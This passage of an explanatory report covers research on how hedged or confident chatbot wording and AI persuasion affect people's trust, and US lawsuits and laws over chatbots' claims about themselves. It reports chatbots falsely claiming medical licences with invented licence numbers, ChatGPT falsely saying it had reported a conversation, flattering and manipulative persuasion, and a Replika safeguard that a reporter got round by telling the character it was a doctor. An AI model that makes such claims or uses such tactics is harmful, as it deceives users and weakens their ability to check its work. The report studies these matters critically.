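People who saw plain answers agreed with the system 81% of the time, compared with 75% in the first-person group. They also got fewer questions right, 64% against 73%. A fourth group, which had no AI, got 74% right and spent less time on each question. Nearly everyone in that group searched the web, but only about a fifth of those who saw plain answers did.

The benefit of hedging came mainly from the questions that the system got wrong:

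| What people saw | Correct when the system was right | Correct when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% |
| Plain answers only | 89% | 33% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92% | 44% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89% | 52% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 95% | 33% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83% | 48% |

With plain answers, people accepted two-thirds of the system's mistakes. A first-person hedge brought this down to about half, which is still worse than the 35% of people who got the same questions wrong with no AI. (Kim and colleagues had not planned this breakdown in advance, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

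The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right. The hedges helped largely because half the answers were wrong, so almost any extra suspicion would improve the score. If the system had been right 95% of the time, the same hedges would mostly have cast doubt on correct answers.

Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones. The evidence is thin, because the two hedged groups did not differ significantly in how often they agreed with the system or how many questions they got right. The first-person group also wanted to use the system less, scoring 2.9 on a five-point scale compared with 3.4 for the impersonal group. A company could see that as a commercial reason to avoid first-person hedges.

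### What readers infer from an explanation

A language model often assigns a low probability to a doubtful answer, but users normally don't see that number. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could work it out from the model's explanations. The 301 participants each read answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

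The models' own probabilities contained useful information about their mistakes, but very little of it reached the participants. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. The participants' estimates were higher for the right answer only about 59% or 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

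The researchers then had the models write explanations in three tones, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", and at three lengths. Confident wording and longer explanations both made people more confident, but the longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. This is a reason to worry about the unrequested tables and analysis that GPT-4 gave the BCG consultants, since extra text can reassure a reader without adding better evidence.

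Some versions differed in more than tone. In a question about two carts that collide and stick together, the unsure version included a confused remark about the carts' direction, which might have raised doubts by itself. The shortest versions avoid this problem because they contain only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

Steyvers and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's own confidence, by keeping only the responses in which it happened to match. People's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yet their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most participants lacked the expertise to find a better answer, so knowing that the model was unsure helped them little. A hedge is more useful to a supervisor who can check another source, as Kim and colleagues' participants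 could by searching the web and the accountant can with the ledger.

Small differences in phrasing can have large effects. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". They relied on "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time and "I'm pretty confident it's" 84% of the time. These percentages are all multiples of four, which would fit about 25 judgements per phrase. With so few judgements, the gap between any two similar phrases is uncertain, though the gap between 4% and 96% is clear.

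### How many errors get through

Wording affects the number of mistakes a supervisor lets through even when the system makes just as many. The calculation is:

errors that pass = number of answers × share that are wrong × share of wrong answers accepted

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 10% are wrong. If users accept 90% of the wrong answers, 90 errors get through. If more cautious wording reduces acceptance to 60%, 60 get through. The developer would have to cut the error rate from 10% to about 6.7% to achieve the same reduction without changing the wording.

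Caution may also make people doubt the 900 right answers. If acceptance of those falls from 90% to 60% too, users will check 270 more right answers to catch 30 more wrong ones. The accountant, who spends a minute on a check and ten hours correcting a missed error, would spend five more hours checking and save 300 hours of corrections.

An AI system can reduce unwarranted trust and keep most of the warranted trust if it hedges only when it is wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) added hedges to exactly those turns on which an AI partner was wrong. People's acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%. Their acceptance of the right turns went from 79% to 74%, a change that could be due to chance.

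The researchers could do this because they already knew which turns were wrong. When they let the partner hedge according to its own uncertainty, it hedged on 29 wrong turns and 13 right ones. The misplaced hedges made people doubt correct turns, and overall people told right turns from wrong ones about as well as they had without hedges. A developer therefore needs a good estimate of when the model is likely to be wrong, in addition to letting it sound unsure.

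Hedging can also lower people's confidence in themselves. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of marking uncertainty in a model's response. The one with the largest effect lowered users' confidence in their own final answers from 4.25 to 3.96 on a five-point scale. This drop might be reasonable, since those answers drew on the model's response, but a supervisor who loses confidence in their own judgement may also become less willing to overrule the system.

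### Talking people out of right answers

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared a single sentence with a whole conversation. In one experiment, 420 students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then received advice on five of them from an AI assistant. For the last of the five, the researchers chose a question the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. The assistant always recommended the wrong answer.

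Of the students who saw only a line stating that the wrong answer was correct, 17% switched to it, compared with 42% of those who discussed the question with the assistant for up to five minutes. The recommended answer was the same, so the conversation itself made the difference. It is less clear which part of the conversation mattered, since the assistant could give reasons and respond to objections. Across the experiments, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. This is only a correlation, but it is concerning because training on users' approval tends to encourage flattery.

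The assistant's record also mattered, but only if students knew what it was. Before the last question, the assistant had argued for the right answer four times or for the wrong answer four times. Jones and colleagues told half the students the correct answer after each round. These are the shares of students in the conversation groups whom the assistant talked out of a right answer:

| | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
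|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row could be due to chance. Students who had no feedback were no more wary of an assistant that had been wrong every time. Office workers who never find out which of a chatbot's answers were wrong are in much the same position, as are drivers whose cars have not yet failed.

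Feedback did not protect everyone, though. Two-thirds of the students who had seen the assistant get four answers right changed their own answer to a fifth question when the assistant disagreed, even though they had been almost sure of it. Their trust was reasonable given the evidence they had, but it made them easier to mislead.

Students' trust in the assistant started high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes, although Jones and colleagues had expected it to start low and grow as the assistant proved reliable. None of the students had used this assistant before, so their initial trust must have formed earlier. It may have come from other chatbots, from reputation or from marketing, and the experiments can't separate these.

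The researchers instructed the assistant to argue for a particular answer, which the maker of an ordinary chatbot would not normally do. The 42% therefore shows how far a conversation can sway people who had good reason to keep their answers, not how often chatbots talk people out of correct answers in daily use.

### Facts, true or false, in large quantities

Much of the research on what makes AI conversation persuasive comes from politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 British political issues. The researchers randomly assigned the models different instructions and counted the factual claims in their replies. Instructions to supply facts and evidence made the models 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction to persuade, according to The Decoder's *AI persuades best by overwhelming people with information*. Each additional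 claim moved opinion by about 0.3 percentage points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

Claims could persuade people without being true. When GPT-4o was told to supply a lot of information, 62% of its statements were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Further training also increased persuasion. One method, which used a reward model to pick out the most persuasive replies, added 2.3 points on average, while using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training added 1.6. A developer can therefore make a small model much more persuasive without making it more knowledgeable.

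Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with people who persuade professionally or competitively. Participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinion by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, four of whom were world champions. Coaching the debaters on how the AI had beaten them did not close the gap.

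The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to human length and speed. Without these limits, the AI wrote nearly 300 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 and took a minute and a half. The limits also reduced the number of factual claims it made, from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

Emphatic language does not explain the advantage either. The AI used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders, although it also used fewer hedges. This suggests that in a long exchange the amount of material matters more than its tone. It does not contradict the experiments on confidence wording, which tested whether people accept a single answer. An assistant that avoids phrases like "I am certain" could still overwhelm a supervisor with details.

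Participants were very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). They felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

In a separate experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised donations by 21 pence per person compared with a conversation on another subject, while professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence. The effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they detected no effect on a new decision to give.

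These experiments measured political opinions and donations, not trust in the AI system, and no participant was supervising the chatbot's work. Someone who changes their mind about a tax policy after talking to a chatbot is not necessarily less likely to check the chatbot's work. The results on false claims probably apply best to supervisors, because a supervisor who reads a long justification also has to spot the inaccurate parts, often in less time than a paid participant has.

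### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks, whereas most persuasion experiments pay people to sit through an argument. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot and then a single, openly persuasive conversation.

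Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for a single open conversation. On a finer scale of attitudes, the open conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument.

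That is a good reason to worry less about elections, but it is less reassuring for supervisors. How much covert argument people received depended on how often they brought up economic policy, which may not have been often. The accuracy of a chatbot's work comes up all the time, usually because the supervisor raises it. When the accountant asks whether the figures are right, the reply directly addresses the question the accountant is trying to decide.

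The 21 points may also shrink over time. If the researchers measured opinions soon after the open conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up suggests that most of the change would fade within a year. But a supervisor can send the memo within ten minutes, before the effect fades.

### Recognising promotion in a reply

Marian Friestad and Peter Wright's persuasion knowledge model (1994) is one explanation of how people defend themselves against advertising. Over the years, people learn what sellers want and which tactics sellers use. When they recognise an attempt to persuade them, they can use this knowledge to discount the message.

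The defence depends on recognising the attempt to persuade. When a car commercial appears in a television ad break, most adults know that the carmaker paid for it. Promotion in a chatbot's reply can be harder to recognise because it may share a sentence with the answer the user wanted. ChatGPT's "lab partners" pitch to Brooks, for example, was also a compliment on his research.

Warnings can give people some of the knowledge they lack about a chatbot. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested warnings on 60 British policy issues, chosen because AI had been especially persuasive on them in earlier work. A label on the chatbot had little effect, but a card shown before the conversation reduced persuasion. The card disclosed that the chatbot was trying to persuade the reader and reproduced its instructions word for word. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect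 against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a brief lesson also gave people some protection.

By contrast, a warning had no detectable effect in *Just the Facts* (2026), where an AI argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. When people were told that the AI would try to persuade them, their belief still fell by about 9 points on average. Removing the facts and reasoned arguments made the AI much less persuasive. These results may conflict less than they seem to, because the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect of the warning. The warning was also simpler and did not include the chatbot's actual instructions. And someone who knows that a chatbot wants to change their mind can still reasonably accept good evidence from it.

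In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model instructed to argue either for or against it. Participants who heard the case for the theory reported more trust in AI afterwards than those who heard the case against it, and found the model more informative. The experiment can't show whether the misleading conversations raised trust or the accurate ones lowered it. Either way, participants' trust was a poor guide to whether the model had misled them. Instructing the model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies, which suggests that developers can do more about the problem than users can.

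Commercial persuasion is closer to the concerns of consumer law. Jones and colleagues cite experiments by Tang et al. (2025) and Werner et al. (2024) in which conversations with language models changed consumers' behaviour. Researchers also have to ask participants what they noticed to learn whether people recognise a sponsored answer, because a shopper might notice the promotion and still buy the kettle, or reject the kettle without noticing the promotion.

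A chatbot could also favour its own maker without being paid by a sponsor. To measure this, researchers could ask a model to compare two products, then repeat the question with the brand names swapped. If the model rated the same product higher whenever it carried the maker's name, the name would be affecting its judgement. This test could help check whether Claude follows Anthropic's rule that it should be candid about the company's products. Asking a model for its opinion of its maker would be much less informative, because the maker's products may really be better or worse than the alternatives.

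### Marketing and conversation in the same people

Marketing and chatbots' replies have mostly been studied in separate experiments. The telephone survey measured what people inferred from the name "Autopilot" before using a system. Kim and colleagues varied the replies but introduced everyone to the same invented search engine. Comparing the sizes of the two effects would mean comparing drivers with people answering medical questions.

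*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) comes closer to combining them. It varied how people were introduced to language models, which affected the mental capacities they attributed to the models, and then observed how people used a model called Theta. When Theta's explanations were inconsistent, people were less confident in their answers (4.2 against 5.2), but their accuracy did not reliably change. They were also slightly *more* confident when Theta was wrong than when it was right, and spent less time on the question. A marketing department might call a model a companion, but that is different from exaggerating the model's reliability, and an inconsistent explanation is different from a false "I have checked".

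None of the experiments described here tests the same people with both an exaggerated advance description and confident or hedged replies. Research on persuasion may also miss this question because of how it defines its subject. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of health, politics, e-commerce, misinformation and charity, and included only those in which a model generated text intended to persuade. A chatbot that sounds confident because raters liked that style would fall outside this definition.

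The missing comparison would not be hard to design. Researchers could adapt Singer and Jenness's cautious and enthusiastic training materials for a chatbot and have half the participants read each version. Within each half, some people would receive hedged replies and others confident ones, with the same mix of right and wrong answers. Researchers could then count how many wrong answers each group accepted and see whether confident replies cancelled out the effect of the cautious materials. They would need to run the experiment with and without feedback, because the students in Jones and colleagues' study became warier of a bad assistant only when they found out it had been wrong.

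## American states and what chatbots say about themselves

A state that wants to stop a chatbot from saying something may not have to prove that the wording changes people's decisions, though researchers try to measure this. On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, which runs the role-playing service Character.AI, because one of its chatbots had told a state investigator that it was a licensed psychiatrist. Pennsylvania relied on its law against practising medicine without a licence. California has a newer law against AI systems that imply they hold health licences. Florida and eight other states have sued OpenAI under their general laws on deceptive business practices.

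### The investigator's conversation with Emilie

Character.AI users chat with "characters", each of which is the company's language model following a description of a personality. Users have made more than 18 million characters, and the service has over 20 million monthly users, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026). The department, which oversees doctor licensing in the state, opened the case with this petition.

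One of its investigators, working from Harrisburg, opened a free account with a government email address and searched for "psychiatry", which brought up many characters. He chose Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He described symptoms including sadness, constant tiredness and a lack of motivation. Emilie brought up depression and suggested booking an assessment.

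The investigator then asked whether Emilie could do the assessment to see whether medication might help. Emilie replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor", and claimed to have studied at Imperial College London, practised for seven years and registered with Britain's General Medical Council. British registration does not entitle anyone to treat patients in Pennsylvania, so he asked whether it was licensed there. "I actually am licensed in PA," Emilie replied. It said it had done "a stint in Philadelphia" and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid Pennsylvania medical licence number.

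A careful patient might well have asked the same questions and found the answers reassuring. The BCG consultants had a similar problem when they asked GPT-4 to check its own work. But a licence number is easier to test than a claim like "I have checked these calculations", because anyone can look it up in the state's public register.

Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act forbids anyone but a medical doctor to practise medicine, to purport to practise it, or to "hold forth" as authorised to practise it, by title or otherwise. The department therefore need not show that Emilie gave bad advice or that anybody followed it. The Act also lets a court issue an injunction without proof that any individual was injured. The department is asking for an order to stop the conduct, not for money. The Shapiro Administration, the governor's office, announced that it was also seeking a preliminary injunction,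 which would apply while the case continued.

The department adds that Emilie had about 45,500 "user interactions" by 17 April 2026. This figure counts how often people used the character, not how often it falsely claimed to hold a licence. An interaction might be a single message or a whole conversation. If it is a message, someone who talked to Emilie every evening for a month could account for hundreds, and most users may never have asked about a licence. The figure does suggest that Emilie was not an obscure character used only by the investigator.

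### Role-play, disclaimers and a character that a user made

Character.AI tells users that its characters are not real people, that what they say "should be treated as fiction", and that nobody should rely on them for professional advice. Levy (2026), in *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI after its chatbot allegedly told a state investigator*, reports that the company pointed to these disclaimers in a statement to the Associated Press. According to the law firm Dechert, the company also argues that a user who knows a conversation is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it.

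That would be a strong argument against a customer seeking compensation, but it is weaker here because the Medical Practice Act does not require reliance. The company would do better to argue that a fictional psychiatrist does not "hold forth" as a doctor. An actor who plays a surgeon on television is not practising medicine, even if the script includes a licence number. Emilie's description, "You are her patient", reads like an invitation to play a part. The investigator had also created his own character to talk to the others, so a court could decide that he was taking part in a story.

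But television viewers can't question the surgeon. A viewer might meet the actor in the street, describe some symptoms and ask whether the actor was really licensed in Pennsylvania. If the actor said yes and gave a number, it would be much harder to call the answer part of the show. The investigator asked Emilie about his own state, and Emilie answered with what looked like a real registration. A user cannot tell from the words alone whether such an answer is part of the story.

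The disclaimer is meant to settle this, and for many adults it probably does, but a later and more specific statement contradicts it. The California Psychological Association complained about a similar character on the service, saying that the small notice at the bottom of the screen was "not enough". Data Privacy and Security Insider, a legal commentary site, likewise warns AI companies that disclaimers may not protect them if their chatbots can claim credentials, offer assessments and produce false licence numbers.

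The company can also say that it did not create Emilie. Dechert describes the character as user-created, and the user presumably wrote the words "Doctor of psychiatry". A federal law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, generally protects websites from liability for material that other people supply. That might help the company with the description, but it is less likely to help with PS306189, which no user seems to have typed and which the company's own model produced during a conversation. The department accuses the company of "allowing" the character to talk to the public while presenting itself as a doctor, so the department does not need to show that an employee wanted Emilie to claim a licence.

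### What a test conversation can prove

Unlike the California DMV with Tesla, Pennsylvania had no offending web page to copy, so its investigator had to start a conversation with the chatbot and see how it replied. Journalists and campaigners can do the same. In 2024, WIRED showed that a customer service system from Bland AI would readily claim to be human, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489* (2025).

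*As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI, Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors* (White, 2026) describes how a reporter for the news organisation Spotlight PA tried the investigator's approach on other services after Pennsylvania sued. The reporter picked a ready-made medical character if there was one, and otherwise typed a description that would produce a doctor. Chatbots on five services (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed in the same test, so developers can evidently prevent this, at least in simple tests.

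The tester's own messages can affect the result. A character that the reporter generated on Replika first said that it couldn't give medical advice and recommended a healthcare provider. The character gave a licence number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. This shows that Replika's safeguards were easy to get round, but it is poor evidence that the chatbot would deceive a user with a real illness. The evidence about Emilie is better because the character already claimed to be a psychiatrist when the investigator found it, and he asked whether it had a licence without telling it to claim one.

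Chance affects the result too, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. A single transcript proves that the system can make a false claim, but not how often it does so. If a chatbot makes the claim in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that an investigator will see it at least once in *n* independent tests is:

chance of catching it = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a chatbot claims a licence in one conversation out of 50, an investigator who runs 10 tests has only an 18% chance of seeing the claim. The chance rises to 64% with 50 tests and reaches 95% with about 150. A few conversations without the claim are therefore weak evidence that a chatbot is safe.

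This would matter even more if Pennsylvania won, because the department would have to keep talking to Character.AI's characters to check that they had stopped claiming licences. Even 300 test conversations without a false claim would be consistent with a rate of nearly 1%, or nearly 10,000 conversations in every million. The investigators would also have to use the public app or website, as the first one did, since a model can behave differently when software developers connect to it directly.

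The company itself is better placed to measure the problem. If it keeps its users' conversations, it can search them for replies that mention a licence, and a court could order it to share the results. But those conversations may be very private, especially when people have told a supposed psychiatrist about their depression. Pennsylvania also invites the public to report chatbots through an online form, a hotline and an email address, and has a 12-member task force to look into them. These reports come from people who weren't running a test, but they can't show how common a problem is because most users will never file one.

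### A sale before any ruling

No court appears to have ruled on Pennsylvania's claim yet. Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 to sell its business under court supervision. In its notice to users, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds." Pennsylvania's case was only one of these problems. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) mentions several lawsuits from families whose teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service.

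Bankruptcy freezes most lawsuits against a company, but governments enforcing their regulatory powers are exempt, so Pennsylvania can probably continue its case. The harder problem is that the defendant may soon no longer run the service. On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the app, the brand and the AI models, with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million and reports that state regulators were pushing back before a court hearing in December.

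A coalition of 40 attorneys general had already filed a notice in the bankruptcy. They pointed out that the company had restricted children's access to some features voluntarily, so a buyer could reverse the change (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). A buyer could also reverse anything the company has done voluntarily about characters that pose as doctors. If Pennsylvania wins an order against Character Technologies alone, it may have to go back to court to make the new owner obey it.

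### California's ban on implied health licences

Pennsylvania is applying an old law about doctors to chatbots, while California decided to write a new law. California already made it a crime for unlicensed people to use certain medical titles, but the committee that examined the bill thought these laws covered only people and corporations that misrepresent themselves, and it was unclear how they applied to chatbots. The committee's example was a Character.AI character called "Therapist", which opened conversations by claiming to be a licensed and certified counsellor. Emilie, by contrast, mentioned a Pennsylvania licence only when the investigator asked.

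The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), which the governor signed on 11 October, lets state licensing boards enforce the existing rules on titles against any company that develops or deploys an AI system if the system uses a forbidden term in its "advertising or functionality". The Act also prohibits terms that imply a licensed human is providing the system's advice.

A company breaks the rule if its advertisement promises "a licensed therapist in your pocket". Because the rule also covers "functionality", the company breaks it if its chatbot tells a patient during a conversation that it is a licensed therapist. The legislature named companies that develop or deploy a system, so it matters less whether a user wrote the character's description. California's 2023 law on partly automated cars, by contrast, covers how carmakers name and market a feature. A dashboard message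 to a drowsy driver might count as marketing, but a regulator would have to argue that it does.

Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, so a chatbot can produce a very large number of violations. Suppose a company publishes one advertisement containing the phrase "licensed therapist" once, and a million people see it. The company's chatbot also has 100,000 conversations in a month and falsely describes itself as a licensed therapist in 2% of them, using the phrase three times in each, or 6,000 times in total.

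| Where the phrase appears | People or conversations reached | Uses of the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| One advertisement | 1,000,000 people | 1 |
| Chatbot, false claim in 2% of conversations | 2,000 conversations | 6,000 |
| Chatbot, after the company cuts the rate to 0.1% | 100 conversations | 300 |

On this count, the chatbot produces 6,000 times as many violations as the advertisement, even though the advertisement reached 500 times as many people. Treating the chatbot more severely makes some sense, because a patient who hears the claim while deciding whether to see a doctor is more likely to act on it than someone who scrolls past an advertisement. But the difference in persuasion was far smaller than 6,000-fold in the experiment by Jones, Wong and colleagues, where a conversation was about two and a half times as likely as a single line of advice to make students abandon a right answer.

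The count could also be different, because the Act doesn't define a "use". A court might count each viewing of an advertisement as a use of the phrase, in which case the advertisement would account for a million violations and the chatbot for 6,000. The Act also doesn't set a penalty for each violation, so the number matters only when a court or board applies penalties from elsewhere in California law. A company can't safely assume that the total will be small, because even a rare false claim adds up over millions of conversations.

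Companies may respond by blocking the phrase "licensed therapist" altogether. This would be easy, but it would also block "I am not a licensed therapist", which is legal and is what a confused patient needs to read. A better filter would check whether the reply presents the chatbot as licensed.

AB 489 also covers only health professions. It would not help the accountant whose chatbot claimed to have checked a memo, and it would not stop a chatbot that implied no licence from confidently recommending the wrong dose of a drug. Other states have restricted the service itself. According to Dechert, Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee have limited the use of AI to provide mental and behavioural health services, which leaves less room for dispute over the exact wording of a reply.

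New York's Senate passed a bill in May 2026 that deals directly with disclaimers. Under its terms, chatbot operators could not escape liability by telling users that they were talking to a machine. It would also allow penalties of up to $15,000 a day. A daily maximum avoids the problem of counting phrases, but a company would face the same limit for one false claim a day as for a thousand. (The bill then went to the Assembly, the other house of the legislature.)

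### Florida's complaint against OpenAI

Laws on deceptive business practices are much broader than laws on medical titles. On 1 June 2026 Florida's attorney general sued several OpenAI companies and Sam Altman under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also contains allegations about suicides, shootings and children's data. Paragraph 209, the most relevant part for supervisors, lists representations and omissions that the state considers deceptive.

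Some of these allegations concern marketing. Florida alleges that OpenAI falsely told the public that ChatGPT was safe (209(a)), could carry out complex tasks (209(b)) and went through adequate safety testing (209(d)). The state also quotes Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". It describes one advertising campaign in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm and another in which it helps a family's tamale business, and alleges that the advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

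A court can examine these public claims much as Judge Cox examined the name "Full Self-Driving", but they still aren't easy to prove false. ChatGPT can carry out many complex tasks, and OpenAI might argue that Altman's phrase about experts was obvious exaggeration. Florida's evidence of unreliability includes a study that found errors in about 45% of AI answers on world events. But that study covered several chatbots, and mistakes about the news are poor evidence of whether ChatGPT can help a farmer map a field.

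Florida also describes lawyers who should have checked ChatGPT's work. One in California had to pay a $10,000 fine for using court cases that ChatGPT had invented, and one in New York had to pay $5,000 for similar mistakes. Both clearly relied too much on ChatGPT, but the fines don't show why. The lawyers may have believed an advertisement, found the invented cases convincing, or run out of time.

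In another example, ChatGPT told someone who asked about tax, "You do NOT need a CPA" (certified public accountant). That may be good advice for a person with one salary and no investments, but it discourages people with more complicated finances from getting a check that might catch ChatGPT's mistakes.

Paragraph 209(c) is different because it concerns ChatGPT's own replies. Florida alleges that OpenAI falsely presents ChatGPT as humanlike through its use of "I", "emotive language" and similar features. On Florida's account, the false representation occurs whenever ChatGPT writes to a user as though it were a person with feelings, even if OpenAI publishes no advertisement.

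The state also presents this allegation as an unfair practice. In paragraph 177(j), it alleges that OpenAI designed and offered a product that "falsely represents itself as having human emotions" to earn users' trust and keep them engaged. This version may be easier for the state to defend in court, because OpenAI can hardly deny that it designed and offered ChatGPT, though it might deny that a sentence its model generated is a statement by the company.

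Florida's argument about pronouns looks weak. The state has to show that a practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment, a test close to the FTC's, and most people who read "I" in a chatbot's reply know that they are using software. They could see the same word on a ticket machine without assuming that the machine was conscious. Emotive language is more serious, because a lonely user might trust a chatbot more, or spend more time with it, if it says it cares about them.

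Whether a chatbot says "I" is usually irrelevant to a supervisor. If the accountant's chatbot wrote "The figures passed a check" instead of "I have checked these calculations", the claim could be just as false. In the experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" made people agree with the system less often, and impersonal hedges had a weaker effect. A court order restricting the word "I" could therefore leave false assurances in place while removing some honest expressions of doubt.

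If a court accepted paragraph 209(c), it would be treating the words in ChatGPT's replies as representations by OpenAI. None of the items in paragraph 209 is about ChatGPT claiming to have checked its own work, but a later case about such a claim could then focus on whether it was false and whether it misled anyone.

### Why "providing" covers more than "advertising"

Florida can bring this kind of claim because its Act applies to "trade or commerce", which it defines as "advertising, soliciting, providing, offering, or distributing" any good or service. The word "providing" extends the Act to what happens after the sale.

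ChatGPT's messages to Allan Brooks show the difference. The "lab partners" pitch promoted a subscription, so a law limited to advertising might well apply to it. But when ChatGPT falsely told him that it had reported their conversation to OpenAI, he was already paying, and the message did not recommend buying anything. A lawyer using an advertising law would have to argue that the false reassurance was really meant to keep him as a customer. Under a law like Florida's, it would be enough that the message was part of the service that OpenAI was providing. (Brooks lives in Canada, so this is only an illustration.)

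The definition also covers services that a company provides "by sale, rental, or otherwise", which helps Florida argue that it includes people who use the free version of ChatGPT. The state argues that these users give OpenAI valuable data instead of money.

Besides bringing ChatGPT's replies within the Act, Florida has to prove that they were unfair or deceptive. OpenAI may argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers more strongly than it protects advertisements. If the state succeeds, the maximum civil penalty is $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation is wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. Here too, the total depends heavily on how the judge counts violations. A thousand deceptive conversations could cost OpenAI $10 million if each were a separate violation, but only $10,000 if the judge treated the design behind them as a single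 violation.

### Eight more states

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They rely on their consumer protection laws and also allege that OpenAI created a public nuisance by endangering their residents' health. Stanciuc (2026) summarises the complaints in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*.

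The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, and that this earned users' trust. They say ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to harm themselves or others. Their claim goes further than Florida's complaint about pronouns because it connects ChatGPT's manner to what users did afterwards. It is also harder to prove, because the states would have to separate the effect of the agreeable tone from the effects of the advice itself and of whatever troubles led people to ask for it.

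Arizona alleges more specifically that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and at times discourages them from telling their parents, the authorities or friends. If Arizona has transcripts to support this, a court could judge them without deciding whether ChatGPT sounds too human. A worried teenager's parent is also the person most likely to notice that a chatbot's advice is dangerous.

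The states also allege that OpenAI's statements to the public misled people into thinking that ChatGPT underwent adequate safety testing, an allegation similar to Florida's paragraph 209(d). Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also complain about AI agents that hacked into other companies, and that Idaho warns of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". These dangers may be real, but they have little to do with whether a reply misled a consumer, and they make the lawsuits harder to assess as a test of deceptive-practices law.

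OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports a fuller response, in which the company said that users under 18 need a parent's or guardian's permission and that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. An average can hide a few people who use it for hours, as Brooks did, and they are the ones most likely to appear in a lawsuit. The figures also don't rebut the allegation that OpenAI deceived adults.

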